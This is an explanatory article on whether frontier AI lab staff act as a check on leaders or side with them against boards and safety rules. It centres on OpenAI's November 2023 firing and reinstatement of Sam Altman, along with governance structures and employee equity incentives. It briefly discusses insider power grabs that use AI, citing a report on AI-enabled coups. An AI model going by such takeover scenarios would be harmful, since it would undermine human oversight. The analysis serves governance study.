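# Whether frontier-lab staff side with leadership against boards and formal rules

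## How boards, rules and employees can limit a lab's leaders

Frontier labs are companies that develop the most capable general AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab's leadership, meaning its chief executive and senior executives, runs it day to day. On paper, the leadership answers to a board of directors and to formal rules: the company's charter, the board's powers, the company's published safety policies and its legal duties.

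The power of a board or a rule depends partly on what employees do when their leaders want to get around it. Suppose a chief executive wants to release a new model and the board's safety committee forbids it. She can't release it alone. She needs engineers to put the model on the servers, security staff to grant access, and someone to switch off the tests that would normally hold up the release. The committee's order will stop her if these people refuse, but not if they go along with her.

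In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. People have argued ever since about what to conclude from this about lab workforces. The argument matters most for an insider power grab, in which people inside a lab use its AI to gain power that no law or legitimate process gives them. A leader who tried that would, at least for now, need help, most likely from the staff.

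### Who can dismiss the leader

In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, including the for-profit subsidiary through which it raised money. The directors had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without investors' approval. They did so on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. But four days later he was on his way back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

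OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. The Group's directors therefore decide whether to dismiss the chief executive, as at any ordinary company, and the Foundation can replace the directors if they won't act.

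It is unclear whether the nonprofit's board alone holds that last power. The California Attorney General's *Final Executed MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the agreement OpenAI signed to get its restructuring through, gives the board the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors but omits the word "sole" for removing them. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, describes the right to fire directors as non-exclusive. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, however, Delaware's attorney general spoke of a sole power both to appoint and to remove. If the critics are right, somebody else (presumably the shareholders) could remove directors who had defied a popular chief executive, and a repeat of 2023 might go faster.

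Altman is a director of the OpenAI Foundation, and most Foundation directors also serve on the Group's board. Transformer called the two boards virtually identical in October 2025 and said that the Foundation's members largely defer to Altman. The membership has changed slightly since then. In July 2026 the heads of two banks, Nubank and BNY, joined OpenAI's boards, as Dina reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026). In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He and Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, attend the company's board only as non-voting observers, which keeps them at some distance from its commercial business. Their committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own safety thresholds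 would allow it. Ordinarily, though, Altman or his designee decides whether a model is safe to release, as Stokel-Walker notes.

Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026, divides power differently. Its filing for that sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and who elect and remove four of its seven directors. The trust can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, based on the same filing. Trustees who wanted him gone would have to persuade those four directors to vote him out, or replace them with people who would.

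Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote, in which the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. Any four of them can decide how to vote that share, according to Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't reach a majority, its votes follow the split among public shareholders, as Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Amodei therefore can't use the founders' share alone, but the founders together can always outvote the public on those three seats.

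The trust has weak points. The directors it chooses are a majority of the board only when all four of its seats are filled. On 7 October 2026 one was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. He can't break a tie where he has a conflict of interest, which presumably includes a vote on his own job, but he can in many other disputes. loops also pointed out that the agreement governing the trust was unpublished, so outsiders couldn't tell on what terms somebody might dissolve it. There is little separation between the trustees and the company they oversee. In August a trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the trust to become an Anthropic executive, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist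 Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026).

According to the filing, Anthropic employees other than the founders receive their own class of shares, which have no economic value and carry a vote on "certain limited matters". This gives staff a small formal voice, which is rare, but falls far short of the power to choose or remove the leader.

Google DeepMind has no comparable body. It is part of Google, and its head, Demis Hassabis, answers to Google's management, which in turn answers to the board of the parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and controlling shareholder of Meta. Elon Musk's xAI belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX, where he controls the vote. If a board dismissed Zuckerberg or Musk against his will, he would probably replace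 its members. The remaining limits on the leaders of those companies are the law, the market and employees' willingness to do as they ask.

### What employees can do about it

An employee who objects to what the leadership wants can refuse the work, argue inside the company, leave, or disclose the matter to someone who can act on it. Each of these has a cost to the employee, largely in lost pay.

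Labs pay their staff partly in equity, an ownership stake or a contractual share of profits whose value rises and falls with the company's. Equity vests, meaning that employees earn it, over their time at the company. A hypothetical engineer has a grant of $4 million that vests evenly over four years; the numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is typical. If she leaves after eighteen months, she keeps $1.5 million and gives up $2.5 million. If the company's value has doubled since the grant, she gives up $5 million. Even vested equity may be hard to turn into cash, because shares in a private company have no open market. Staff wait for a tender offer, an arranged sale in which they can sell some of their equity. Until she sells, the engineer loses money whenever the company's value falls, whether a reckless leader or a cautious board caused it.

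Arguing internally is the least risky way for employees to oppose their leaders, though it may lose them a promotion or a manager's goodwill. It warns leaders of discontent. Those who depend on their staff's enthusiasm have reason to listen, because people who feel ignored work less hard and may later do something more damaging. But a leader who has already decided can hear everyone out and still go ahead.

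Refusal goes further, and an employee who refuses can lose the job and any unvested equity. It works well when the task needs a particular person or when many people refuse together, because the company then faces a delay that spending money can't prevent. If only one engineer in fifty refuses, a manager gives the task to another. Employees also need to know what a task is for in order to refuse it. Someone who changes an access permission on request may not know that the change helps bypass a safety committee.

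Resignations hurt a lab because few people know how to train the most capable models, and its competitors would like to hire all of them. Departing staff also take knowledge with them, which no contract can fully prevent. The employee gives up unvested equity, colleagues and any further say in what the lab does. When the people who object most leave, the remaining workforce is more agreeable to the leadership, so a trickle of resignations on principle can make the next objection weaker.

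A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, the board or the public. Whistleblowers risk dismissal, a lawsuit over confidential information, and a reputation that makes other employers nervous. Legal protection depends on whom the employee tells and what the law covers, so it may not extend to someone who reports a plan that is dangerous but legal. Unlike the other courses open to employees, whistleblowing doesn't require many of them to act together. A board can't dismiss a chief executive over something it doesn't know about, and one employee with a document can inform it.

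### Check or collaborator

Those who see staff as a check on leaders have a strong case. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, argues that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through a society, though it warns that AI could end this dependence. A frontier lab looks like an extreme case of such dependence. Its most valuable asset is a group of people who could get another job within days. A leader can't coerce them, and if they leave, the lab's money and computer chips become much less useful. Many of them also joined because they believed in a mission, often the safe development of AI, and took the charter and safety policies as promises made to them personally. They are closest to the work and would notice a breach first. On this argument, a leader who tried to escape the rules would lose the people she needed before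 she got very far.

The opposing case is that employees will side with a lab's leader against the board and the rules. Their wealth is in the company, so they lose money when a board blocks a release or removes a successful chief executive. The chief executive hired them, sets their pay and talks to them every week, while most of them have never met a director. People who distrust a lab's leader tend not to apply, and those who come to distrust him tend to leave, so the staff increasingly consists of people who think he is right. On this argument, belief in the mission may make matters worse, because employees who think humanity's future depends on their lab reaching advanced AI before a less careful rival will see a rule that slows the lab down as a threat to humanity. A leader can win the support of such a staff without bribing or deceiving anyone, just by telling them that the board is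 in the way.

Both arguments depend on staff being hard to replace. If they are, their threat to leave is equally powerful whether they make it for the leader or against him. The disagreement is about which side they take, and that probably depends on the occasion. The most telling cases will be those in which staff's financial interests conflict with the rules. If staff defend a safety policy at real cost to their own equity, that is strong evidence that they restrain leaders. We learn much less if they defend a leader whose survival also protects their equity, because loyalty, greed or honest conviction could each explain their support.

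Sometimes the board is wrong, a possibility to which neither side gives much weight. Directors can act on bad information, explain themselves badly, or pursue a quarrel of their own, and a board that answers to nobody is itself a concentration of power. Employees who resist such a board may be acting as a useful check on it. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review of the dismissal at OpenAI later concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety, though the dynamics are still disputed. A board's duty to defend the public does not show that it was doing so in a particular dispute. Safety policies can also be out of date or badly drafted, and breaking them may then do no harm.

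### How to read a dispute

To tell these possibilities apart, one has to ask the same four things of each dispute.

- Who opposed whom? "The staff" rarely act as one body, and former employees may say what current ones can't.
- What did staff stand to gain or lose? This includes equity, but also their jobs, their standing and the survival of the company.
- What did they know at the time? An employee who backs a leader without having heard the board's reasons hasn't told us what he would do after hearing them.
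- What came of it? A leader may change course after a protest for reasons that have nothing to do with the protest.

Most of the numbers on this subject come from letters and petitions, which can overstate support because signing is public. Colleagues can see who signed, managers may see it too, and a missing name can be as conspicuous as a present one. In a company of 100 people, for example, 30 might truly support a letter and sign it at once. Another 40 don't care much but sign once those 30 have, because holding out is awkward. A further 25 privately disagree and sign only when the list reaches 70 names and abstaining starts to look disloyal. The letter then has 95 signatures, though only 30 people believe in it. If the letter threatens resignation, it is also uncertain how many signers would leave, because the threat demands little of them until they have to carry it out.

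Signature counts can also understate agreement. Signing a letter that criticises the leadership is riskier than staying silent, so a letter with 40 signatures might have the support of 400 people, or of only the 40 who signed.

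## OpenAI in November 2023: the firing, the staff letter and the reversal

OpenAI's staff signed their letter in support of a leader the board had already dismissed. The directors had told them almost nothing about why they dismissed him. Most of what outsiders now know about the board's reasons comes from a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, one of its founders. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026.

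### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director. In the announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the directors referred to a "deliberative review process" and said that he had not been "consistently candid" and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, was to step down as chairman of the board but remain OpenAI's president. He quit that day. Three more people left within hours, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to a report in The Information relayed by SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

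Four directors remained. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another co-founder, was the only one who worked at the company. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of these three held equity in OpenAI.

The directors spent the weekend negotiating with Altman. Fortune (2023) reported that Murati, whom they had just appointed to replace him, was trying to rehire him. On Sunday night the directors turned Altman down and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. A few hours before the stock market opened on Monday, Satya Nadella, chief executive of OpenAI's biggest backer, Microsoft, announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman to run an AI research group (Shontell,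 2023, *The OpenAI saga is far from over*). Microsoft also committed to hiring any other OpenAI employee who chose to join them.

The staff letter circulated on Monday 20 November, and nearly everyone at the company signed it. That night the directors still refused to give way and were ready to test whether people would really quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. On Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman and Brockman back.

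The following week, Altman and Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, gave staff the details in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Taylor became chair of the board, which also included the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, who stayed on. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Altman told staff that OpenAI hadn't lost a single employee. Pachocki and two other researchers had come back.

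### What staff demanded, and how many signed

In the letter, staff accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company" in how they dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They complained that the directors still had not clearly stated what Altman had done. They also objected to the replacement of Murati after two days, which InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes them as calling "against the best interests of the company". They concluded that the directors were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI".

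The staff letter's most striking charge was that the board had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever confirmed under oath, in a deposition on 1 October 2025, that Toner had said something like this, and more bluntly. According to the transcript, which a LessWrong user posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, she was replying to executives who had told the directors that OpenAI would collapse unless Altman returned, and that its collapse would go against the mission.

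Her answer is a defensible reading of the directors' duty. The nonprofit's purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at most tasks, benefits humanity. If the company ever threatened that purpose, closing it would serve the mission better than saving it. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, though in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. Staff had heard no evidence that the circumstances were extreme, but they had heard that a director might let their employer collapse, which was reason enough for alarm even if they had no opinion of Altman.

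The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI" and join the new Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them there were positions for everyone. A signer who later decided to stay could have pointed to the word "may". The next sentence was firmer, according to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. It said they would take this step "imminently" unless the board met their conditions, which were that all the current directors resign, that the board first appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd" (Hurd is a former US congressman), and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman.

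The number of signatures rose fast on Monday. Late that morning in New York, Shontell put it at over 500 of about 700 employees. FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* also reported more than 500, but out of roughly 770, the total other outlets later used. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* later reported more than 700. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to people with direct knowledge of the matter cited by The Irish Times. The last 240 or so therefore signed after most of their colleagues already had, and pressure to sign may have influenced them more than it did the first 500.

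Staff got the two things that mattered most to Altman's position, his return as chief executive and the departure of most of the directors who had fired him. They didn't get everything they asked for. D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, stayed on the board, and Hurd did not join it. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

### Why the directors gave way

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and stay in office, but they couldn't run the company without staff, computing capacity and money. Nearly all the staff were threatening to leave. Microsoft, which supplied most of the computing capacity and had pledged up to $13 billion, was offering them jobs. Shontell thought OpenAI's venture investors, among them Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive Capital, would have little confidence in the company without Altman and Brockman.

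If the directors had held out and everyone who signed the letter had left, Shear would have been running a company of 23 people, whose customers were already contacting Anthropic and other competitors. Altman would have been doing much the same research at Microsoft, with most of the same colleagues, and OpenAI's nonprofit would have had no authority over him there. The directors would still have controlled OpenAI, but they would have lost any influence over the people whose work they were supposed to oversee.

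Sutskever testified that, on the weekend after the dismissal, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He said he was very unhappy about it, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The merger seems unlikely to have helped with a staff already in revolt.

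Microsoft helped staff create this pressure. The American Bazaar reported that within a day of the dismissal, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ them. Mass resignation is normally difficult to organise because each person has to find a new job, will probably lose her colleagues, and can't be sure that anyone else will follow. Microsoft removed all three difficulties by offering everyone a place on the same team under the same bosses. Other companies were recruiting too (Salesforce's chief executive offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay), but only Microsoft proposed to take the whole staff together.

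Microsoft needed the staff as well. Nadella testified that he had worried about employees leaving en masse and had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or going to Google or Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reported. If only those two had joined Microsoft, it would have gained two well-known executives, while OpenAI would have kept its researchers and models and continued under Shear. Microsoft might also still have owed OpenAI billions under their existing agreements, as Shontell pointed out.

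The order of events suggests that the staff deserve much of the credit, or blame, for Altman's return. Microsoft, the investors and OpenAI's own executives pressed for it all weekend, and the directors responded by hiring Shear. The directors gave way only after almost all the staff had signed the letter. The timing isn't proof, because Microsoft's offer became public only a few hours before the letter did, and by Monday investors were also exploring legal action. But no investor appears to have sued by then, and Nadella said in interviews that he would support Altman at either company, so he was not insisting on a particular outcome. McCauley testified that Nadella seemed interested in restoring the old leadership. Nadella denied demanding it, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*.

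Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, concluded that the threatened loss of talent ended the dispute, and that Nadella's guarantee of jobs at Microsoft forced the board to back down. That seems about right, because losing the staff was the one thing the directors couldn't withstand, and Microsoft's offer made the threat believable.

Investors may also have helped to draft the letter. Shontell wrote that she understood one of the venture capital firms had done so, but she named neither the firm nor her source. If she is right, the staff's demands were partly those of investors with a great deal of money at stake, though the staff still decided for themselves whether to sign.

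Employees had used the threat of leaving against OpenAI's leadership some years earlier. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz describe the episode in their April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, which the commentator Zvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Executives had discussed a fundraising scheme known inside the company as the "countries plan". According to Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, Brockman's goal was to set up a prisoner's dilemma among governments, so that each would feel it was dangerous not to fund OpenAI. Several employees talked about quitting, and the executives dropped the plan. One participant recalled that losing staff always mattered more to Altman than the risk that the plan might cause a war between great powers. Brockman says he wasn't serious about the plan. If the participant is right, a few employees restrained OpenAI's leaders with the same threat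 that almost the whole staff later used to bring Altman back, even though the earlier group had no guaranteed job at Microsoft.

### Sutskever's vote and his signature

The dismissal also began with employees. The board had six members, including Altman and Brockman, so the three independent directors needed Sutskever's vote for a majority, and he supplied much of their evidence.

In his deposition, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left. He discussed his concerns with the independent directors, and when one or more of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots, he responded with a 52-page memo. On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives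 and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the three independent directors, in a form that would disappear after they read it. He feared a leak, and he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. So did several of the stories, and Sutskever admitted that he hadn't checked them with the other people involved. One section concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released in November 2023, had to go before the panel that reviewed models for safety. Sutskever had believed Murati's account of what Altman said about this, but he testified under oath that he didn't know whether the model went through the review. He said the episode had taught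 him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". His reliance on secondhand accounts weakens the memo as evidence on particular incidents, but it doesn't show that Murati was wrong. Sutskever said that nothing he had learned since had changed his view.

Ilya Sutskever badly misjudged his colleagues. OpenAI's lawyer read him a sentence from a Wall Street Journal article that said he had expected employees to cheer. He corrected it, saying he "had not expected them to cheer" or "to feel strongly either way". He knew the staff better than any other director, had worked with them for years, and was planning to remove their chief executive. If he didn't foresee the revolt, the three directors who came in for board meetings were unlikely to.

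By Monday Sutskever had apologised in public and signed the letter, which called for his own resignation as a director. The Irish Times reported that staff had been pressing him to change sides. At the trial he called the reversal a "Hail Mary", according to Observer, and said he had felt that without it "the company would be destroyed". The proposed merger may also have influenced him, since he strongly disliked it and his fellow directors did not. He said he hadn't worried about losing his equity.

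None of this means Sutskever changed his mind about Altman. In court in May 2026, he still said Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). By then he held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, and he believed the company was probably paying his legal fees. Giving testimony that damaged its chief executive was against his financial interest, which makes the testimony more credible.

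### The board's case against Altman

Toner and McCauley gave their reasons for firing Altman in video depositions that Musk's lawyers played to the jury. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). McCauley described "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. She also spoke of repeated crises, which she attributed to Altman's behaviour. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

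This is a serious complaint for a board like OpenAI's. The independent directors had other jobs and came to the office mainly for meetings. They couldn't inspect the company's models or read its internal messages, so they knew roughly what the chief executive chose to tell them. If he misled them, they couldn't tell whether he was following any of the rules they were supposed to enforce.

Farrow and Marantz report, for example, that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a compulsory safety review. Altman briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. McCauley found out because an employee pulled her aside as she left the meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Boards need this kind of help from staff. One employee was enough to provide it here, but the incident also shows how much the directors depended on somebody deciding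 to speak up.

The New Yorker investigation draws on Sutskever's material, which it puts at about 70 pages of messages rather than 52 (perhaps because he wrote more than one memo), and on notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 to found Anthropic. Farrow and Marantz found no "smoking gun" in either. They describe many smaller incidents, such as Altman offering two people the same job or misrepresenting safety requirements, each of which a reader might dismiss. Some directors nevertheless took the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted with his role, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Amodei's agreement with Sutskever carries some weight because the two were never close, but less than a disinterested person's would, because Amodei is Altman's competitor.

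The board's case was hard to make in a press release. If a director had published three of the incidents, people could have dismissed them as trivial. Publishing the whole memo would presumably have exposed Murati as its main source just as the board was asking her to run the company. Secrecy before the vote made sense if Sutskever was right that Altman would have stopped it. Secrecy after the vote is much harder to defend, because the directors had already acted and the people they needed to persuade were waiting for an explanation.

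Altman and Brockman, meanwhile, were talking to many people. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that the two men were phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." Her account is second-hand, but Farrow and Marantz also report that Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house and that, by his own account, his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day. Nadella couldn't get a clear explanation from the directors either, and called their handling of the affair "amateur city". Their silence therefore hurt their standing with both the staff and Microsoft, whose computers OpenAI relied on.

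### Altman's reply and the WilmerHale review

Altman denies being dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court in May 2026. He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" that took him by surprise, and said the board had given little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming, as Quartz (2026) reported. On a call the weekend of his dismissal, the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call told The New Yorker that he answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman said he didn't recall this.

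The trial did not settle whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman. Musk's suit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. The jury rejected his claims on 18 May 2026 because he had filed them too late, and did not rule on their merits, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

The closest thing to a verdict on the firing is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which finished in March 2024 after dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents. In the summary that OpenAI published, the firm blamed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. It found that the directors had described their reasons accurately in the announcement and had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It criticised the directors for acting quickly, without warning key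 stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer, and for failing to anticipate that they would destabilise the company. Sutskever, who wanted Altman out, also says the process was "rushed", because the board was inexperienced.

The review offers some support to both sides. It found that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal, but that does not mean the conduct could not have justified it, and the lawyers accepted that the decision was up to the directors. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review had also concluded that the directors who fired Altman acted in good faith. Taylor and his fellow directors nonetheless expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board.

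McCauley's testimony suggests that safety was relevant to the dismissal, even though the firm found that concerns about product safety did not cause it. She said doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit's board was really overseeing the company, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A director with no complaint about any current product could still want a chief executive who would tell the board about a dangerous one.

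The review also has weaknesses. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had both joined the board in the settlement that returned Altman to his job, though Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. OpenAI published only a summary. Farrow and Marantz report that the review was narrow and that many current and former employees were shocked by how little the company disclosed. Altman told Farrow and Marantz he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings, but a person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie".

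### Whether staff were right to resist

Staff had good reasons to oppose the board, whatever one thinks of Altman. Four directors had removed the chief executive without giving an example of what he had done. They had then replaced his successor after two days and told the executives that the end of the company might be acceptable. Employees have no duty to take such decisions on trust, especially from directors they have barely met. Only the staff and Microsoft could stop the board. On this view, the revolt was a healthy check on the directors.

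The staff's demands count against this argument. Staff complained that the directors had not explained themselves, but they didn't make an explanation one of their conditions. They demanded that Altman return and that the directors resign. They could instead have demanded that the board give its evidence to an independent investigator and keep Altman on leave until the investigator reported. The inquiry came only after Altman was back in charge, and Taylor, whom the staff had proposed as a director, helped oversee it. By then, of the directors who had wanted Altman gone, only D'Angelo still had a vote.

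Some employees came to regret the board's loss of safety expertise. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

The letter is also weaker evidence of faith in Altman than one would expect from the 97% figure. Its signers included Sutskever, who had written the case against him, and Murati, who had supplied most of the screenshots. They probably knew more of the evidence than anyone else on the staff.

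## Why almost all of OpenAI's staff signed

Sutskever's signature shows that people could sign the letter without having confidence in Altman. Signers may have wanted to protect their equity, admired Altman, believed the mission was in danger, or resented directors who wouldn't explain themselves. They may also have signed because colleagues were pressing them, because they feared being among the few who hadn't, or because they expected the threat to work without their having to carry it out. Most signers probably had more than one of these motives.

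Staff who signed for different reasons would behave differently in the next dispute. An engineer who signed to protect her equity would back whichever side protects it, which one day might be the board. If she signed out of devotion to Altman, she would follow him even if it hurt her own interests. If she signed because everyone around her had, she might have signed a letter against him with different colleagues around her.

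### The Thrive tender offer

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff were weeks away from being able to sell some of their equity. Around April, the investment firm Thrive Capital and others had bought employees' shares at a $27 billion valuation. Thrive was now leading a tender offer at a valuation of at least $80 billion, more than 60 times OpenAI's annualised revenue, according to The Information's *Thrive Capital to Lead OpenAI Tender Offer*. The valuation settled at about $86 billion, 3.2 times the April valuation. The buyers planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other investors.

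Staff would have sold only part of what they held. A billion dollars was about 1.2% of the company at that price. Divided evenly among 770 employees, with nobody else selling, it would have come to $1.3 million each. The rest of their holdings would have stayed in OpenAI, so they needed the company to keep doing well after the sale closed.

The dismissal endangered both the sale and the value of any equity staff kept. Farrow and Marantz report that Thrive paused its investment within hours and suggested that the deal would go through only if Altman returned. On Saturday three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they now expected no sale, or one at a lower price. By that night the sale appeared safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. Then the directors hired Shear. On Monday Fortune (2023) pointed out that the buyers hadn't yet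 wired the money, and called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. The Information reported that the sale was back on track once the board had reinstated him.

By making the sale depend on Altman, Thrive gave several hundred employees a financial reason to want him back. Employees who followed the news could see that they were much more likely to get their money if he returned. Thrive could have promised to buy under Shear, perhaps at a lower price, and staff would then have had less reason to fight for Altman.

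### What a $1 million stake was worth

An engineer whose equity was worth $1 million at the April valuation would have had about $3.2 million at the tender price ($1 million × 86/27). If nearly all her colleagues left, the company would have almost no researchers and soon few customers, and her equity would be worth close to nothing. On Monday 20 November both outcomes were realistic, and Altman's return looked like the surest way to the better one, whether or not she liked him.

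Sums of this size were ordinary at OpenAI. Base salaries typically started at $300,000, and the usual equity package was worth $2 million over four years, according to Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, which summarizes a December 2023 Business Insider report. An employee on those terms earned more from equity than from salary even if the company's value never rose. Some employees had far larger packages.

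OpenAI's staff have had much more money at stake since then. In late 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock from about 400 current and former employees, at a valuation of $157 billion. Each could sell up to $10 million (Goldman, 2024, *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees*). In October 2025 current and former staff sold roughly $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*. The American Bazaar reported an average payout of about $11 million, which implies around 600 sellers. By the spring of 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion.

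| Date | OpenAI's valuation | Equity worth $1 million in April 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | $27 billion | $1.0 million |
| November 2023 | $86 billion | $3.2 million |
| Late 2024 | $157 billion | $5.8 million |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $18.5 million |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | $31.6 million |

The figures in the last column are too high because they ignore dilution. Whenever OpenAI issues new shares, the old ones become a smaller fraction of the company. Even so, an engineer who had kept all her equity would have had several times more to lose from a botched dismissal in 2026 than in 2023.

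OpenAI makes staff hold their equity for two years before they can sell it, according to The American Bazaar. People who sold in October 2025 had therefore received their equity by about October 2023, a month before the dismissal. Many of them must have signed the letter. They can't have known how much their equity would be worth, but if they signed to protect it, they made a very good decision.

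The same rule makes the tender offer a weaker explanation for newer staff. OpenAI hired quickly after it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and nearly all of those recruits signed. If the two-year wait already applied in 2023, none of them could have sold equity to Thrive that December, so the immediate payout can't have been their reason, though they may still have cared about what their equity would be worth later.

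Richer employees may not be more obedient. Someone who has already sold $10 million of stock can afford to resign on principle, while a colleague whose wealth is all in unsold stock may feel trapped. The company also sets the terms of these sales. In 2024 OpenAI gave current employees priority if the offer was oversubscribed and guaranteed former employees only $2 million of sales each. Goldman notes that earlier offerings had penalised people who left for competitors. Employees who haven't yet sold therefore have a reason to stay, and to stay on good terms with the people who decide when they can sell.

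### Loyalty, the mission and anger

Some staff plainly admired Altman. Chelsea Voss (2023), an engineer who joined OpenAI in 2019 to work on alignment, wrote publicly on 21 November, the day the board gave way. She said that Altman and Brockman had earned her trust "over and over and over again", and that she felt safe expressing herself to the leadership. She asked the board to consider the value OpenAI had created for millions of people, and said she chose to keep building with these leaders. She seems to have seen loyalty to Altman and belief in the mission as the same thing, because she thought good leadership had produced OpenAI's good results.

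One reply to Voss's post was that no OpenAI employee wanted the value of their equity cut. Nothing in the post disproves that, and since her bosses could read it, an employee who wanted their favour might have written much the same. But Voss described four years of dealing with the two men, which is better evidence of loyalty than a signature, though it comes from only one employee.

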